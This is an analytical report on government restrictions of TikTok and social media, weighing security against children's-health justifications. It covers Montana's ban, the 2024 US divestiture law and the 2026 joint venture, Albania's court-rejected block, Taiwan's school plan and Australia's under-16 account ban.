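When India's government blocked TikTok in 2020, it gave security reasons and did not mention children's health. American politicians described the app both as a Chinese spying tool and as a danger to children. Montana tried to ban it in 2023, and Congress passed a law in 2024 that forced its sale. The argument about children's health played almost no part in the court cases over these measures. The sale in January 2026 changed the app's owners but did not require any change to how its feed holds attention.

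### Montana's ban and its two reasons

On 17 May 2023 Governor Greg Gianforte signed Senate Bill 419 (SB 419), which made Montana the first US state to ban TikTok for the general public. From January 2024, TikTok or an app store would have owed 10,000 dollars each time a user opened the app or had the chance to download it, plus 10,000 dollars for each further day the violation continued. Users faced no penalty. TikTok estimated that about 380,000 people in Montana used the app each month, so a single visit by each of them could have cost the company 3.8 billion dollars.

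The reasons given in the preamble to the Montana Legislature's *An Act Banning TikTok in Montana* (2023) mostly concern China's power over TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, and the risk of espionage. The legislators also accused TikTok of failing to remove, and perhaps promoting, videos that lead minors into dangerous acts, such as cooking chicken in the cold medicine NyQuil, putting metal objects in electrical sockets and cutting off their own oxygen until they faint. They did not mention compulsive use, lost sleep or hours of viewing. The harm to minors they described came from particular videos, which a company can remove without changing its feed.

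The ban would lapse if ByteDance sold TikTok to a company outside the countries that the federal government lists as foreign adversaries, though a sale would not remove any dangerous videos. Gianforte spoke only of surveillance in the Montana Governor's Office's *Governor Gianforte Bans TikTok in Montana* (2023). He had asked legislators to cover every social media app that passes data to a foreign adversary, but they adjourned without considering his proposal. Representative Katie Sullivan proposed a similar amendment to the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 419* (2023), but the final text applied only to TikTok.

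### Consumer protection or foreign policy?

TikTok and a group of its users sued. In *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023), Judge Donald Molloy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana suspended the ban on 30 November, a month before it was due to begin. The ruling was preliminary, so he decided only that the challengers would probably win.

Montana's lawyers presented the ban as ordinary consumer protection, which American states have wide power to provide. They argued that the state could ban a radio that caused cancer even though it carried speech. They relied on a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court had let New York close a bookshop where prostitution took place. Molloy replied that New York's law applied to any building used in that way, whereas Montana's applied to one company. Selecting and posting videos is also a form of expression, unlike prostitution.

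He tested the ban under intermediate scrutiny, the standard that American courts use for laws that burden speech without targeting its message. The law must serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, must not burden much more speech than necessary, and must leave people adequate other ways to communicate. This standard resembles the proportionality test but does not require the government to choose the mildest measure.

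Molloy first rejected Montana's stated aim of protecting consumers, finding little doubt that legislators cared more about China. The best evidence for that aim in the text was an instruction to place the law in the consumer protection chapter of the state code. The sale clause and the legislative debates pointed to China instead. In those debates, Attorney General Austin Knudsen, who wrote the bill, had called TikTok China's "initial salvo" in a coming war. Montana could not rely on foreign policy to justify the law, because that is a federal responsibility, and the federal government was then negotiating with ByteDance over the same security concerns.

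Molloy accepted that protecting children might be an important aim, but Montana's lawyers had not argued the point in their written case, and he did not decide it. He observed that minors could find dangerous videos on other platforms, which cast doubt on whether the state was really trying to protect them.

The ban was also too broad. The same legislature had just passed a general data privacy law, SB 384, so it evidently knew how to regulate every company's conduct. Meta collected similar data, and China could buy information from data brokers or steal it. Montana also had not shown that users could move to another platform. One plaintiff, Carly Ann Goddard, posted videos about ranch life and had 101,000 followers on TikTok but 157 on YouTube.

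Most of Molloy's objections would not apply to Congress, which does have power over foreign affairs. Chan (2024) argued on the legal site Lawfare that TikTok's victory in Montana was a bad sign for any challenge to a federal ban.

### How the 2024 law works

Three months later, Congress began passing such a law by large majorities, and President Joe Biden signed it on 24 April 2024. Its definitions appear in the House version of Congress' *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*. The foreign adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as controlled by one of them in any of three situations:

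- It has its home, headquarters or main place of business there, or exists under that country's laws.
- People or companies from there own at least 20 per cent of it, directly or indirectly.
- Such a person or company directs or controls it.

Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the law. For any other app, the President must find that it poses a significant threat to national security, after giving public notice and reporting to Congress. The operator must also have more than a million monthly users who can post and view content. Congress exempted sites mainly for product, business or travel reviews. The law doesn't consider whether an app is habit-forming, so an American or South Korean app with the same feed as TikTok falls outside it.

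The law forbids app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining a covered app. The maximum penalty is 5,000 dollars for each user who gains access as a result. For TikTok's 170 million American users, that would theoretically come to 850 billion dollars, large enough to concern Apple, Google and Oracle, TikTok's hosting company.

ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The President must determine that the sale ends the foreign adversary's control and rules out any continuing "operational relationship" between the American business and its former owners, including cooperation on the recommender system or an agreement to share data. Reducing ByteDance's holding from 100 to 19 per cent would therefore not be enough if its engineers still ran the feed. ByteDance had 270 days to sell, until 19 January 2025, and the President could grant one extension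 of up to 90 days if there was progress.

### What the Supreme Court upheld

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline and a week after hearing argument. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the constitutional protection of speech applied, and used intermediate scrutiny.

The government had offered two justifications for the law. TikTok collected extensive data, including contacts and possibly location, which Chinese law could compel ByteDance to hand over. China might also use its influence over the recommender system to change what Americans saw without their knowledge. The Court relied only on data collection, finding that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it did not rule on the manipulation argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that decision because publishers also make undisclosed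 choices about what to show.

TikTok's lawyers objected that Congress had left alone other apps that collect just as much data. A similar objection had helped to defeat Montana's ban, but the Supreme Court rejected this one. The justices held that Congress may deal with part of a problem, and that TikTok differed from its rivals because a foreign adversary could exploit its control of the company. They contrasted this with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors. California had singled out games without a persuasive reason, which suggested that it disliked a particular kind of speaker.

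This contrast makes it hard to justify restricting TikTok alone on health grounds, because ByteDance's ownership affects who might obtain a user's data but does not make an endless feed harder to stop scrolling. The government did not defend the law on health grounds, and the Court's reasoning does not depend on any finding about mental health, sleep or compulsive use.

### "Digital fentanyl" and a rival's campaign

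Politicians had nevertheless made health part of their public case. In January 2023 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who would become the law's lead sponsor, called TikTok "digital fentanyl" in a television interview, meaning both that the app was addictive and that it led back to the Chinese Communist Party. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, and much of its raw material comes from China. In March a House committee questioned TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, at a hearing whose title referred to protecting children from online harms.

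The phrase closely resembles "spiritual opium", which a Chinese state newspaper called online games in 2021. Both phrases turn an argument about the time young people spend on a product into one about poisoning, and suggest a foreign supplier. Neither is a testable medical claim.

Meta, which owns Instagram, had a commercial interest in directing attention towards TikTok. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned President Donald Trump at a private dinner the previous autumn that Chinese internet companies threatened American business. In March 2022 The Washington Post reported that Meta was paying Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to turn the public against TikTok. The firm placed opinion pieces and letters in regional newspapers and promoted stories about dangerous TikTok trends, although some of the rumours had first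 spread on Facebook. A Meta spokesman defended the work, saying that every platform should face scrutiny in keeping with its growth.

A year later, Montana's legislators listed similar alleged TikTok challenges, but there is no evidence that they took them from the campaign. Meta's lobbying shows that it wanted TikTok restricted, but does not prove that Congress acted to help Meta. A sale was also not the best result for Meta, since it kept a strong rival in business.

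The law might have been protectionist in another way, because it required a Chinese company to sell a valuable business and in practice favoured American buyers. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade measures, classes both the 2024 law and the order approving the sale as harmful to foreign commercial interests. Amnesty International objected instead on grounds of users' rights. Lauren Armistead, a deputy director there, said Congress had given Meta and Google "a free pass" to go on collecting data, and she wanted rules for all platforms.

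### The joint venture of January 2026

TikTok went offline for about half a day in January 2025, until Trump promised to delay enforcement. He then postponed it repeatedly by executive order, for a year in total, although Congress had allowed at most 90 days. During that year ByteDance kept the access to Americans' data that the government had described to the Supreme Court as a danger to the nation. The delay kept the app available to 170 million users, but it makes the government's claims of urgency harder to believe.

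The sale closed on 22 January 2026. The private equity firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15 per cent of the new company, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, a tenth of a percentage point below the legal limit. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported when the parties signed the deal. The new company controls American users' data and content moderation, but the global TikTok business still manages advertising and online shopping in the United States.

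ByteDance licensed its recommender system to the joint venture. The Democratic senator Edward Markey (2026), who had opposed the 2024 law as rushed, wrote to the company in May that this was the kind of continuing relationship Congress had meant to end. The joint venture promised to inspect the software and to retrain the recommender system on American data. But a Justice Department official had earlier said that TikTok's software contained two billion lines of code and, citing Oracle, that reviewing it would take three years. Markey complained that the company had not explained which parts it would retrain, or when.

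Timothy Edgar, a cybersecurity expert who had filed a brief against the forced sale, feared that oversight of TikTok's data would now weaken. He thought officials had looked at who owned the company when they should have asked how China might obtain Americans' data, according to Montana Free Press' *The first-in-the-nation TikTok ban that wasn't* (2026).

The sale also ended Montana's law. On 20 February the parties agreed that it had triggered the law's lapse clause, as Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Drops Montana-Ban Challenge After Joint-Venture Formation* (2026) reported, and Molloy closed the case. Knudsen praised Trump for finding an American buyer. The law lapsed without anyone having to show that fewer teenagers were seeing dangerous challenges, and no court ruled on whether protecting minors could have justified the ban.

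The federal government also dropped its own restriction, a ban on TikTok on federal devices that Congress had passed in December 2022. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), dated 16 July, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ban did not cover the new version, even though it "looks outwardly identical". The office reasoned that ByteDance no longer had a controlling stake and that the joint venture was revising the recommender system. It relied for its facts on a letter from the joint venture's lawyer. Federal employees may now install TikTok if their agency allows it.

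That conclusion is reasonable for a rule about espionage, if the safeguards work, but it would make little sense for a rule about health, because employees who lost an hour a night to the app can lose as much time to its successor.

### What changed for a teenage user

About two-thirds of American internet users aged 12 to 17 say they use TikTok every week, according to Forrester's *TikTok Seals The Deal With New US Joint Venture*. The sale changed which company is responsible for protecting their data and deciding which videos break the rules. Oracle stored the data before the sale and still does. The joint venture's founding announcement contains no promise about minors' viewing time, night-time notifications or endless scrolling.

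Retraining updates the system's predictions of what a user will like or watch, so it could change which videos appear. It need not change the weight the company gives to watching, and neither Congress nor the sale requires the company to lower that weight. A system trained on American viewers might become better at keeping American teenagers watching. Congress did not provide for measuring their screen time or sleep before or after the sale, so the effect on them is unknown.

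### Lawsuits over the design itself

State attorneys general had meanwhile turned to engagement-optimised design, which the federal law did not address. In October 2023 more than forty states sued Meta, some in a joint federal case and others separately. They alleged that it had built Facebook and Instagram to keep young people scrolling, with features such as infinite feeds and constant notifications, while telling the public that the products were safe. A year later thirteen states and the District of Columbia brought similar claims against TikTok.

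These suits rest mainly on consumer protection law, the power that Montana had claimed for its ban, but in court the states have to prove what a company did. The suits concentrate on design because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A suit over a video about chicken and NyQuil would therefore probably fail, while a suit over autoplay has a better chance because the company designed that feature itself.

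The cases have produced some of the evidence that the campaign to ban TikTok lacked. In October 2024, Kentucky Public Radio and NPR published poorly redacted passages from Kentucky's complaint against TikTok. According to these passages, internal research suggested that a user was likely to form a habit after 260 videos, which could take less than 35 minutes. TikTok's one-hour reminder for teenagers, its best-known health measure, had reduced their average daily use only from 108.5 minutes to 107. TikTok said that the complaint took outdated documents out of context.

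A young woman identified in court as K.G.M., rather than a state, brought the first of these claims to reach a verdict. She said that she had become hooked on YouTube and Instagram as a child and that they had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial in Los Angeles. Meta blamed her difficulties on other causes, including her family life. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded 6 million dollars, half of it punitive, assigning 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta. The verdict concerned one person and cannot establish how often the design harms children, but it matters because thousands of similar claims were pending.

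A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state's attorney general. That case mainly concerned child sexual exploitation and misleading statements about safety, so it is weaker evidence about compulsive use.

California has also tried to change feeds by law. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before giving a minor a feed based on the minor's past behaviour. Without consent, a child can still use the app and see posts from accounts they follow. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block several of the Act's main provisions but blocked a rule about showing the number of likes, according to Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). In March 2026 the same court partly lifted a block on a separate California law on children's online safety, allowing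 its age-estimation requirement for now, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026).

These origin-neutral measures apply to Meta, Google and TikTok alike, so a teenager who switches to another large app is still covered. They are slow, because a company can appeal for years, and it may prefer to pay damages and keep a profitable design unless a court orders a change. But the attorneys general and California's legislators have at least identified the feature they consider harmful, which a company can remove regardless of who owns the company.

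### Taiwan's plan for school networks

Taiwan has stronger reasons than most countries to distrust a Chinese-owned app, since China claims the island as its territory. In October 2025 Taiwan's new minister of digital affairs, Lin Yi-jing, told legislators that the government was concerned about where TikTok stored data, whether Chinese investors controlled it, and whether its content harmed young people. The government was leaning towards blocking it on Wi-Fi in elementary and junior high schools, according to the Taipei Times.

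Lin said that the United States was already working on data and ownership. But the American joint venture was set up to protect American users, so its safeguards do little for children in Taiwan. Lin's ministry was to work with the education and health ministries on harm to minors, and hoped to have proposals by the end of the year.

The proposed block was mild. Schools would not inspect phones, and Lin said that a complete ban would need public agreement because it would affect free speech. Pupils with mobile data plans could get around the block at school, and any pupil could still watch at home. The block might reduce distraction in class, but it was unlikely to cure compulsive use.

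Taiwan already restricted technology in schools by country of origin. Education Minister Cheng Ying-yao said that government guidelines kept Chinese-made hardware and software out of elementary and junior high schools, and that the national academic network had removed content from Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China. This rule is easier to justify as cybersecurity than as child protection. Ko Ju-chun, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang, said that Facebook and Instagram carried more fraud and disinformation than Douyin.

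Another Kuomintang legislator, Hung Meng-kai, asked the government to draw up a list of apps that might harm children instead of dealing with TikTok alone. Hung wanted a review and classification system that would also cover products such as dating apps, Taiwan News reported. To compile such a list, officials would need criteria that apply to American and Taiwanese apps as well as Chinese ones. Lin said his ministry would discuss the idea with the education and health ministries.

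## Albania's one-year TikTok ban and the court ruling against it

Albania's Constitutional Court has ruled on whether protecting children could justify shutting off TikTok for everyone, a question no American court decided. The government blocked the app in March 2025, after the killing of a schoolboy, and a year later the Court ruled that the block had violated freedom of expression and freedom of the press. The judges accepted that the government was trying to protect children, but ruled against it because it had no clear legal power to block a whole platform and had not shown that it needed to.

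### From a killing to a nationwide block

On 18 November 2024 a pupil stabbed 14-year-old Martin Cani to death near a school in Tirana, in a fight linked to a dispute on social media. Parents protested for safer schools, and Prime Minister Edi Rama called for TikTok's closure. *TikTok in Albania, ban ends* (Kryeziu, 2026) notes that there was no evidence the quarrel had taken place on TikTok. Rama argued more generally that such platforms undermine parents' efforts to raise their children, and that a complete shutdown was the only solution because filters had failed in European Union countries.

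TikTok replied that it had found no evidence that either boy had an account. *Albania's highest court says one-year ban of TikTok was unconstitutional* (Goga, Bytyci and Sekularac, 2026) reports that the company also said the clash had not started on its platform. Reuters reported at the time that minors had posted TikTok videos approving of the killing. Those videos were a reason to worry about what TikTok allowed children to post, but they could not have caused the stabbing because they were posted after it.

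Between 25 November and 22 December the government held more than 1,300 consultations with parents and reported that 90 per cent of them supported a shutdown. Some reports put the number of parents at 65,000, or about 50 per meeting. Megi Reçi, a digital rights researcher, told Kryeziu that the government had published no report on the consultation and had not explained its method or who took part. Prime Minister Rama had announced his support for a shutdown before the meetings began.

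The Council of Ministers adopted Decision 151 on 6 March 2025, and the block took effect on 13 March. The decision's terms appear in the Constitutional Court of Albania's *Vendim nr. 31, datë 11.03.2026* (2026), the judgment that later went against the government. Access was to stop for up to twelve months, or until TikTok provided technical tools to control children's access to the platform and to harmful material. The education ministry was to negotiate with TikTok, and with other platforms, about four things:

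- working age checks
- parental controls
- keeping out violence, bullying, hate speech and unsuitable language
- moderation filters adapted to the Albanian language and "national culture"

The government was therefore asking for the kind of filters Rama had dismissed as useless. Like Pakistan, it used the block to bargain over moderation and did not ask TikTok to change how its feed holds attention. A filter for national culture could also remove much content that is harmless to children.

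The education minister, Ogerta Manastirliu, spoke of effects on "children's health and cases of physical violence". In its decision, the government cited incitement to violence, problems in children's psychological and social development, and the protection of personal data. The explanatory memorandum also listed bullying and fake accounts using other people's pictures. Compulsive use, lost sleep and hours of viewing do not appear in the Court's account of either document.

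The government relied mainly on figures from 2024, when children and young people made 80 reports about social networks. Of these, 56 concerned TikTok and covered bullying, humiliation, exposed images, blackmail, fraud, violence and threats. These are real harms, but 56 reports in a year is few for a whole country. TikTok's 70 per cent share may also mean only that young Albanians used it more than other apps. Without usage figures, nobody can tell whether TikTok was more dangerous than Instagram or Snapchat, which stayed online.

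### The election of 11 May

Albania held parliamentary elections on 11 May 2025, 59 days after the block began. Opposition parties accused the government of trying to silence them, which it denied. Civil society and media organisations warned that the ban could suppress new political voices and intimidate people monitoring the campaign.

The timing made the charge plausible, and users could reportedly open the app again by June, although Decision 151 remained in force. This could point to an electoral motive or to a badly maintained block. However, Rama had called for the closure months earlier, and according to Reçi, ruling-party candidates also used TikTok during the campaign. Whatever its motive, a government that blocks a popular channel shortly before an election has a conflict of interest. Albania's government could have avoided this by waiting until 12 May, since nearly four months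 had already passed between the killing and the block.

The Association of Journalists of Albania and the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) Albania challenged the ban in the Constitutional Court on 19 March. On 2 May the court refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case, finding neither irreparable harm nor enough urgency. Two judges voted for suspension. The refusal mattered more to voters than the final ruling, which came ten months after the election.

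### Getting round the block

A VPN gets around a block by encrypting the user's traffic and routing it through a server in another country, so the internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN. To prevent this, a government would also have to block VPN services, which businesses and journalists use for security.

On 13 March, the day the block began, Proton VPN reported that use of its service in Albania was 1,200 per cent above its usual level. It did not say how many people that was, and if the usual level was low, they might still be a small part of TikTok's audience. The company also benefits from publicity about such surges. The figure is good evidence that many Albanians immediately looked for a way round the block, but weak evidence of how many kept using TikTok.

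Researchers have measured circumvention better elsewhere. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) studied Italy after a regulator's order made ChatGPT unavailable there in 2023, and used data from other countries to estimate what would have happened without the block. Google searches about VPNs rose, as did use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides where its users are. The pattern suggested that Italians took some time to get around the block but then succeeded. In Nepal, 15 participants in the survey *Regulating Social Media*, or 13.88 per cent, said they had kept using TikTok during the ban there. The survey was small, but it suggests that VPN use can surge even when most users give up the app. Some Nepalis started using TikTok only after the ban ended, curious because they had kept hearing how popular it was.

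A VPN can make things worse for children. Their traffic passes through another company, which may offer the service for free and make money from data, although one of the government's stated aims was to protect personal data. TikTok may also find it harder to apply Albanian safeguards to a user who appears to be in Germany.

Politicians also evaded the ban. Besides the ruling-party candidates, Kryeziu names Erion Veliaj, the mayor of Tirana, who used TikTok while jailed on corruption charges. Teenagers had little reason to take the ban seriously when parliamentary candidates were posting on the app.

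The government published no evaluation of the ban and no data showing whether children slept better, fought less or spent less time on their phones. Reçi said there were no objective indicators of the ban's effectiveness and no public data on whether TikTok had met the conditions for reopening. Officials could have compared reports of bullying on every platform in 2025 with the 80 from 2024, a crude measure but one that used figures they already collected.

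### A repeal two days before the hearing

On 3 February 2026 the government repealed the ban through Decision 62, saying that the problems had been dealt with. On 4 February, the day before the Court was due to hear the case, the government asked it to close the proceedings because there was no longer a ban to review.

At the hearing, the government's representative, Herold Jonuzaj, said that the repeal was part of negotiations over filters, but that the two sides had not yet finalised a written agreement. Reuters reported that the government cited new "safety mechanisms" at TikTok. Decision 151 had made such tools the condition for reopening the app, yet the government produced no signed commitment and no published test of them. Isa Myzyraj, who heads the journalists' association, took the repeal as proof that the government did not want the judges to examine the ban. The ban would have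 ended by 6 March, so the repeal shortened it by only about a month.

Albanian law lets the Court continue a case about a repealed measure if the public interest requires it. The judges continued this one partly because a government could otherwise restrict basic rights for a few months, repeal the measure before a ruling and never answer for it. This reasoning matters for app blocks, which governments often lift before a court can rule.

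### What the journalists could and could not challenge

The journalists also argued that the ban had harmed the freedom to do business. They described losses to media outlets, shops, musicians, restaurants and lesser-known tourist destinations that relied on TikTok for free publicity. The government replied that only one of their members had an active business registration.

The Court did not decide whether the ban had violated economic freedom, because it held that the two organisations could not bring the claim. They existed to defend journalists and free expression and had not proved any concrete economic loss of their own. A shop or TikTok creator with financial records showing lost income might have obtained a ruling. It remains unsettled in Albanian law whether a government that blocks an app must justify the damage to people who earn their living on it.

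### How the Court reasoned

The Constitutional Court first considered whether the block interfered with free expression. The government had argued that journalists could use other apps. Following the European Court of Human Rights, which once called YouTube a "unique platform", the Albanian court held that TikTok was a means of exercising free expression and press freedom, so the government had to justify the block. The court then applied the usual test of legal basis, legitimate aim and proportionality.

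Albania's constitution allows only parliament to restrict basic rights. Parliament must settle the essentials of a restriction, though the government may fill in the details. Ministers relied chiefly on two laws. One, the electronic communications law, lets anyone offer communications services except where public interest, public security or public health requires otherwise. This gave the government a health ground that Pakistan's and India's blocking laws lack. But the judges found that the law stated only general principles and did not define when, how or for how long the government could block a platform.

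The children's rights law came closer to authorising the ban. When the state agency for children's rights finds harmful material on a network or website, it can ask the responsible authority to block access, and the Council of Ministers decides the measures. The Court found that this did not clearly allow ministers to block an entire platform for all users, including adults. The more severe a restriction is, the more precisely parliament must define the power to impose it. Because parliament had not done so, Decision 151 created the restriction instead of applying one set by law.

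The judges accepted that the government had pursued a constitutional aim, protecting children. The constitution gives children a right to special protection, including from anything that could harm their health, morals or normal development. The judges relied partly on the 80 reports but did not consider how TikTok compared with its rivals. They did not rule on the opposition's charge about the election, which does not appear in their summary of the journalists' claims.

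The Constitutional Court ruled against the block because it was disproportionate. At the hearing, the government argued that it had no technical means of changing a private company's app. The judges considered this relevant but not sufficient, because the government's own explanatory papers listed milder measures: age checks, parental controls, filters in Albanian and cooperation with TikTok. The government also admitted that TikTok had been willing to negotiate. It had therefore not shown that a general block was "the only effective and necessary means" of protecting children (Constitutional Court of Albania, *Periodic Newsletter*, 2026).

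The judges also rejected several arguments that governments commonly make for blocking an app:

- **Other apps remain available.** They may not let journalists reach the same audience, especially young people.
- **The ban is temporary.** It applied to everyone, and its end depended partly on technical changes that TikTok might or might not make.
- **Parents supported it.** The consultation was welcome, but it should also have included the people whom the ban directly affected.
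- **Users can get round it.** European case law holds that access through a VPN does not make a block less serious.

Circumvention therefore counts against a government twice. It makes the block less useful for protecting children but no easier to justify to adults.

The Court also criticised the government for giving the media no transition period to build an audience elsewhere. That seems a little harsh, since Rama had announced his plan months earlier, although nobody could know the date or terms until March.

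### The vote and the dissent

Seven of the eight judges who took part found a violation. The majority was smaller on the questions that matter most to other countries, because two of the seven, Genti Ibrahimi and Asim Vokshi, thought the lack of a legal basis settled the case and gave no opinion on the rest.

| Question | For the government | Against | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the ban have an adequate basis in law? | 1 | 7 | 0 |
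| Did it pursue a legitimate aim? | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Was it proportionate? | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The dissenting judge, Sandër Beci, thought that the laws taken together gave ministers enough authority. He also argued that a small state cannot make a global platform filter its videos or treat Albanian children differently, so a partial measure would probably have been ineffective. In his view, a total block would keep children away from the danger, and it was temporary and closed only one channel.

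Beci was right that Albania had little direct power over TikTok. But the company was willing to negotiate, and the government could have given it a deadline before blocking the app. His point about effectiveness is also an argument against the ban, because a child could install a VPN or post the same video on Instagram.

The ruling had little practical effect on the ban because Decision 151 no longer existed. The Court therefore could not annul the decision and only declared that it had violated the two freedoms. The Court announced the full judgment on 22 April 2026.

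Rama wrote on X that the Court apparently thought 90 per cent of Albanian parents and teachers had been wrong to ask for the closure. According to Euronews Albania's *Rama Reacts to the Constitutional Court's Decision on the Closure of TikTok*, he added that parents and teachers could now feel somewhat relieved thanks to the ban, and that TikTok had reopened only after adding safety measures. The European Conservative's *Albanian Court Rules TikTok Ban Violated Freedom of Expression* reported that he also warned the ruling could encourage slander.

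This misses the point of the judgment. The judges agreed with the parents that children needed protection and praised the government for consulting them. They rejected only the idea that a majority of parents could decide whether everyone else should lose the app. Rama's concern about slander is also unrelated to children's health.

### What a lawful version would have needed

The Court did not rule out blocking a platform, but a lawful block would have needed an act of parliament stating which harms can justify it, who may order it, how long it may last and what protects users against abuse. Requiring a judge to review a block before it begins would be a sensible safeguard, since the Constitutional Court took almost a year to rule.

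The government would also have needed a record of the measures it had tried before the ban. After the killing, it could have sent TikTok its four demands in writing, with a deadline, and published the replies. If TikTok had refused age checks or ignored reports of bullying, ministers could have imposed fines or restricted children's accounts. They could then have defended a total block as a last resort, though they would still have needed to explain why it would work when children could move to other apps. The government would have needed to notify users and media outlets and consult them along with the parents.

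A block could meet all these conditions and still fail as a health measure. The Court examined the law and the government's reasons, and did not need to determine whether violence or bullying had fallen.

On 30 October 2026 Rama said the government would consult parents, teachers and schools about restricting social media for children under 16 or under 18, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania Considers Social Media Restrictions for Minors Amid Rising Youth Violence* (2026). He also proposed fines for families whose children cause damage, more financial help for families, more sport and cultural activities, and a school day that lasts until 5 p.m. The restriction was still a proposal in late November.

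An age limit would address the Court's main objection, because adults and journalists could keep their accounts. It could cover Instagram and Snapchat as well as TikTok. It would still need a proper law and reliable age checks by the platforms. The government demanded these checks from TikTok in 2025 but never showed publicly that TikTok had introduced them.

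## Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from holding accounts on the large social platforms. Albania's government is now considering an age limit too. The Australian law applies regardless of who owns a platform and covers one with Australian founders, so the charge of protectionism is weak. The health case is harder to judge, because researchers have mostly found small effects of social media on the average teenager, and most under-16s kept using the platforms in the law's first months.

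### What the law requires

Parliament passed the law in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it. It made no exception for children who already had accounts or whose parents consented, as PPC Land notes. The law covers services whose sole or significant purpose is to enable online social interaction, and which let users connect with one another and post material. The government's rules exempt messaging, online games, and services mainly for education, health, professional networking or product reviews.

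Each platform must judge whether it fits the definition, and must check again whenever it adds features or people start using it differently, according to *Platforms on notice to comply with Social Media Minimum Age*, published by the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety publishes its own view, but only a court can settle a disagreement. By late November 2025 eSafety had named ten platforms as covered: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, X, Reddit and the livestreaming sites Twitch and Kick. The law did not cover Discord, Roblox, WhatsApp and YouTube Kids, among other services, according to AdNews' *Reddit added to age-restricted social media list* (2025).

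The government had promised to exempt YouTube from the ban, and TikTok compared this to banning soft drinks for minors but exempting Coca-Cola. The government dropped the exemption in July 2025, on eSafety's advice.

The platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The Act does not list the steps, but eSafety told companies to prioritise finding and removing existing accounts, stopping children from changing their age or opening new accounts, handling reports and appeals fairly, and checking ages by some means beyond asking for a date of birth. A company can estimate age from a selfie, infer it from a user's behaviour or examine a document, but it may not make government ID the only option. All of these methods are weakest close to the age limit. Many 15-year-olds have no photo ID, and software that estimates age from a face is typically wrong by about a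 year.

Children and parents face no penalty. The maximum fine for a company was 49.5 million Australian dollars, and in June 2026 the government said it would double this to 99 million (about 69 million US dollars), according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). Reuters' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026) gave the higher figure in November, but ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) still gave the lower one. Meta takes in 69 million US dollars in a few hours, so even the higher fine is a modest deterrent unless a court imposes it repeatedly.

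### Kick and the question of origin

Nine of the ten platforms on eSafety's list are foreign. The exception is Kick, which EducationHQ describes as Australian. Its founders, Ed Craven and Bijan Tehrani, run it from Melbourne. eSafety added Kick to the list five weeks before the law took effect.

Kick's inclusion is good evidence that officials applied the definition without regard to nationality, but it was an easy test. Only 0.2 per cent of Australian children aged 10 to 15 had used Kick in the month before eSafety's first survey, so the country had little to lose by covering it. The exemptions are more informative. They do not protect a local industry, because Discord, Roblox, WhatsApp and YouTube Kids all belong to American companies. Australia therefore has no exemption to justify like the American one for horse racing.

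Some Australian businesses had an interest in the ban. News Corp, the country's largest newspaper publisher, launched a campaign called "Let Them Be Kids" in May 2024, two months after Meta said it would stop paying Australian publishers for news. Newspapers compete with Meta and Google for advertising, but they gain little commercially from a rule that lets the platforms keep their adult users.

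The definition is also flawed from a health point of view because it depends on social interaction rather than engagement optimisation. eSafety's *Twitch assessed as age-restricted social media platform* explains that Pinterest is exempt because people mostly use it to collect images. But Pinterest also has an endless feed of recommended content. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions* says the law protects children from pressures and risks they meet while logged in, and attributes these to the platforms' design. A child without an account loses notifications, follower counts and direct messages, but can still watch one recommended YouTube video after another.

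### The health case and the experts who objected

The government compared the law to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The law's supporters drew heavily on *The Anxious Generation* (2024), in which the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s.

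In October 2024 more than 140 academics and child welfare experts argued in an open letter that an age limit was too blunt an instrument and that platforms should have to meet safety standards instead. A parliamentary committee that had spent months studying social media did not recommend an age limit in its final report. The public had one day to comment on the bill when it reached the Senate, and about 15,000 submissions arrived. Parliament had evidence but hardly any time to compare the ban with milder measures.

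The experts and the government disagreed mainly about how large the harm is and whether social media causes it. Some of the best evidence for the government's view appeared in 2025, after the vote. Jason Nagata and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* on nearly 12,000 American children followed for three years from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later (coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09 in the two later years). A rise in symptoms did not predict more use the following year. One would expect this pattern if social media contributed to low mood, but some other change in the children's lives could also produce it.

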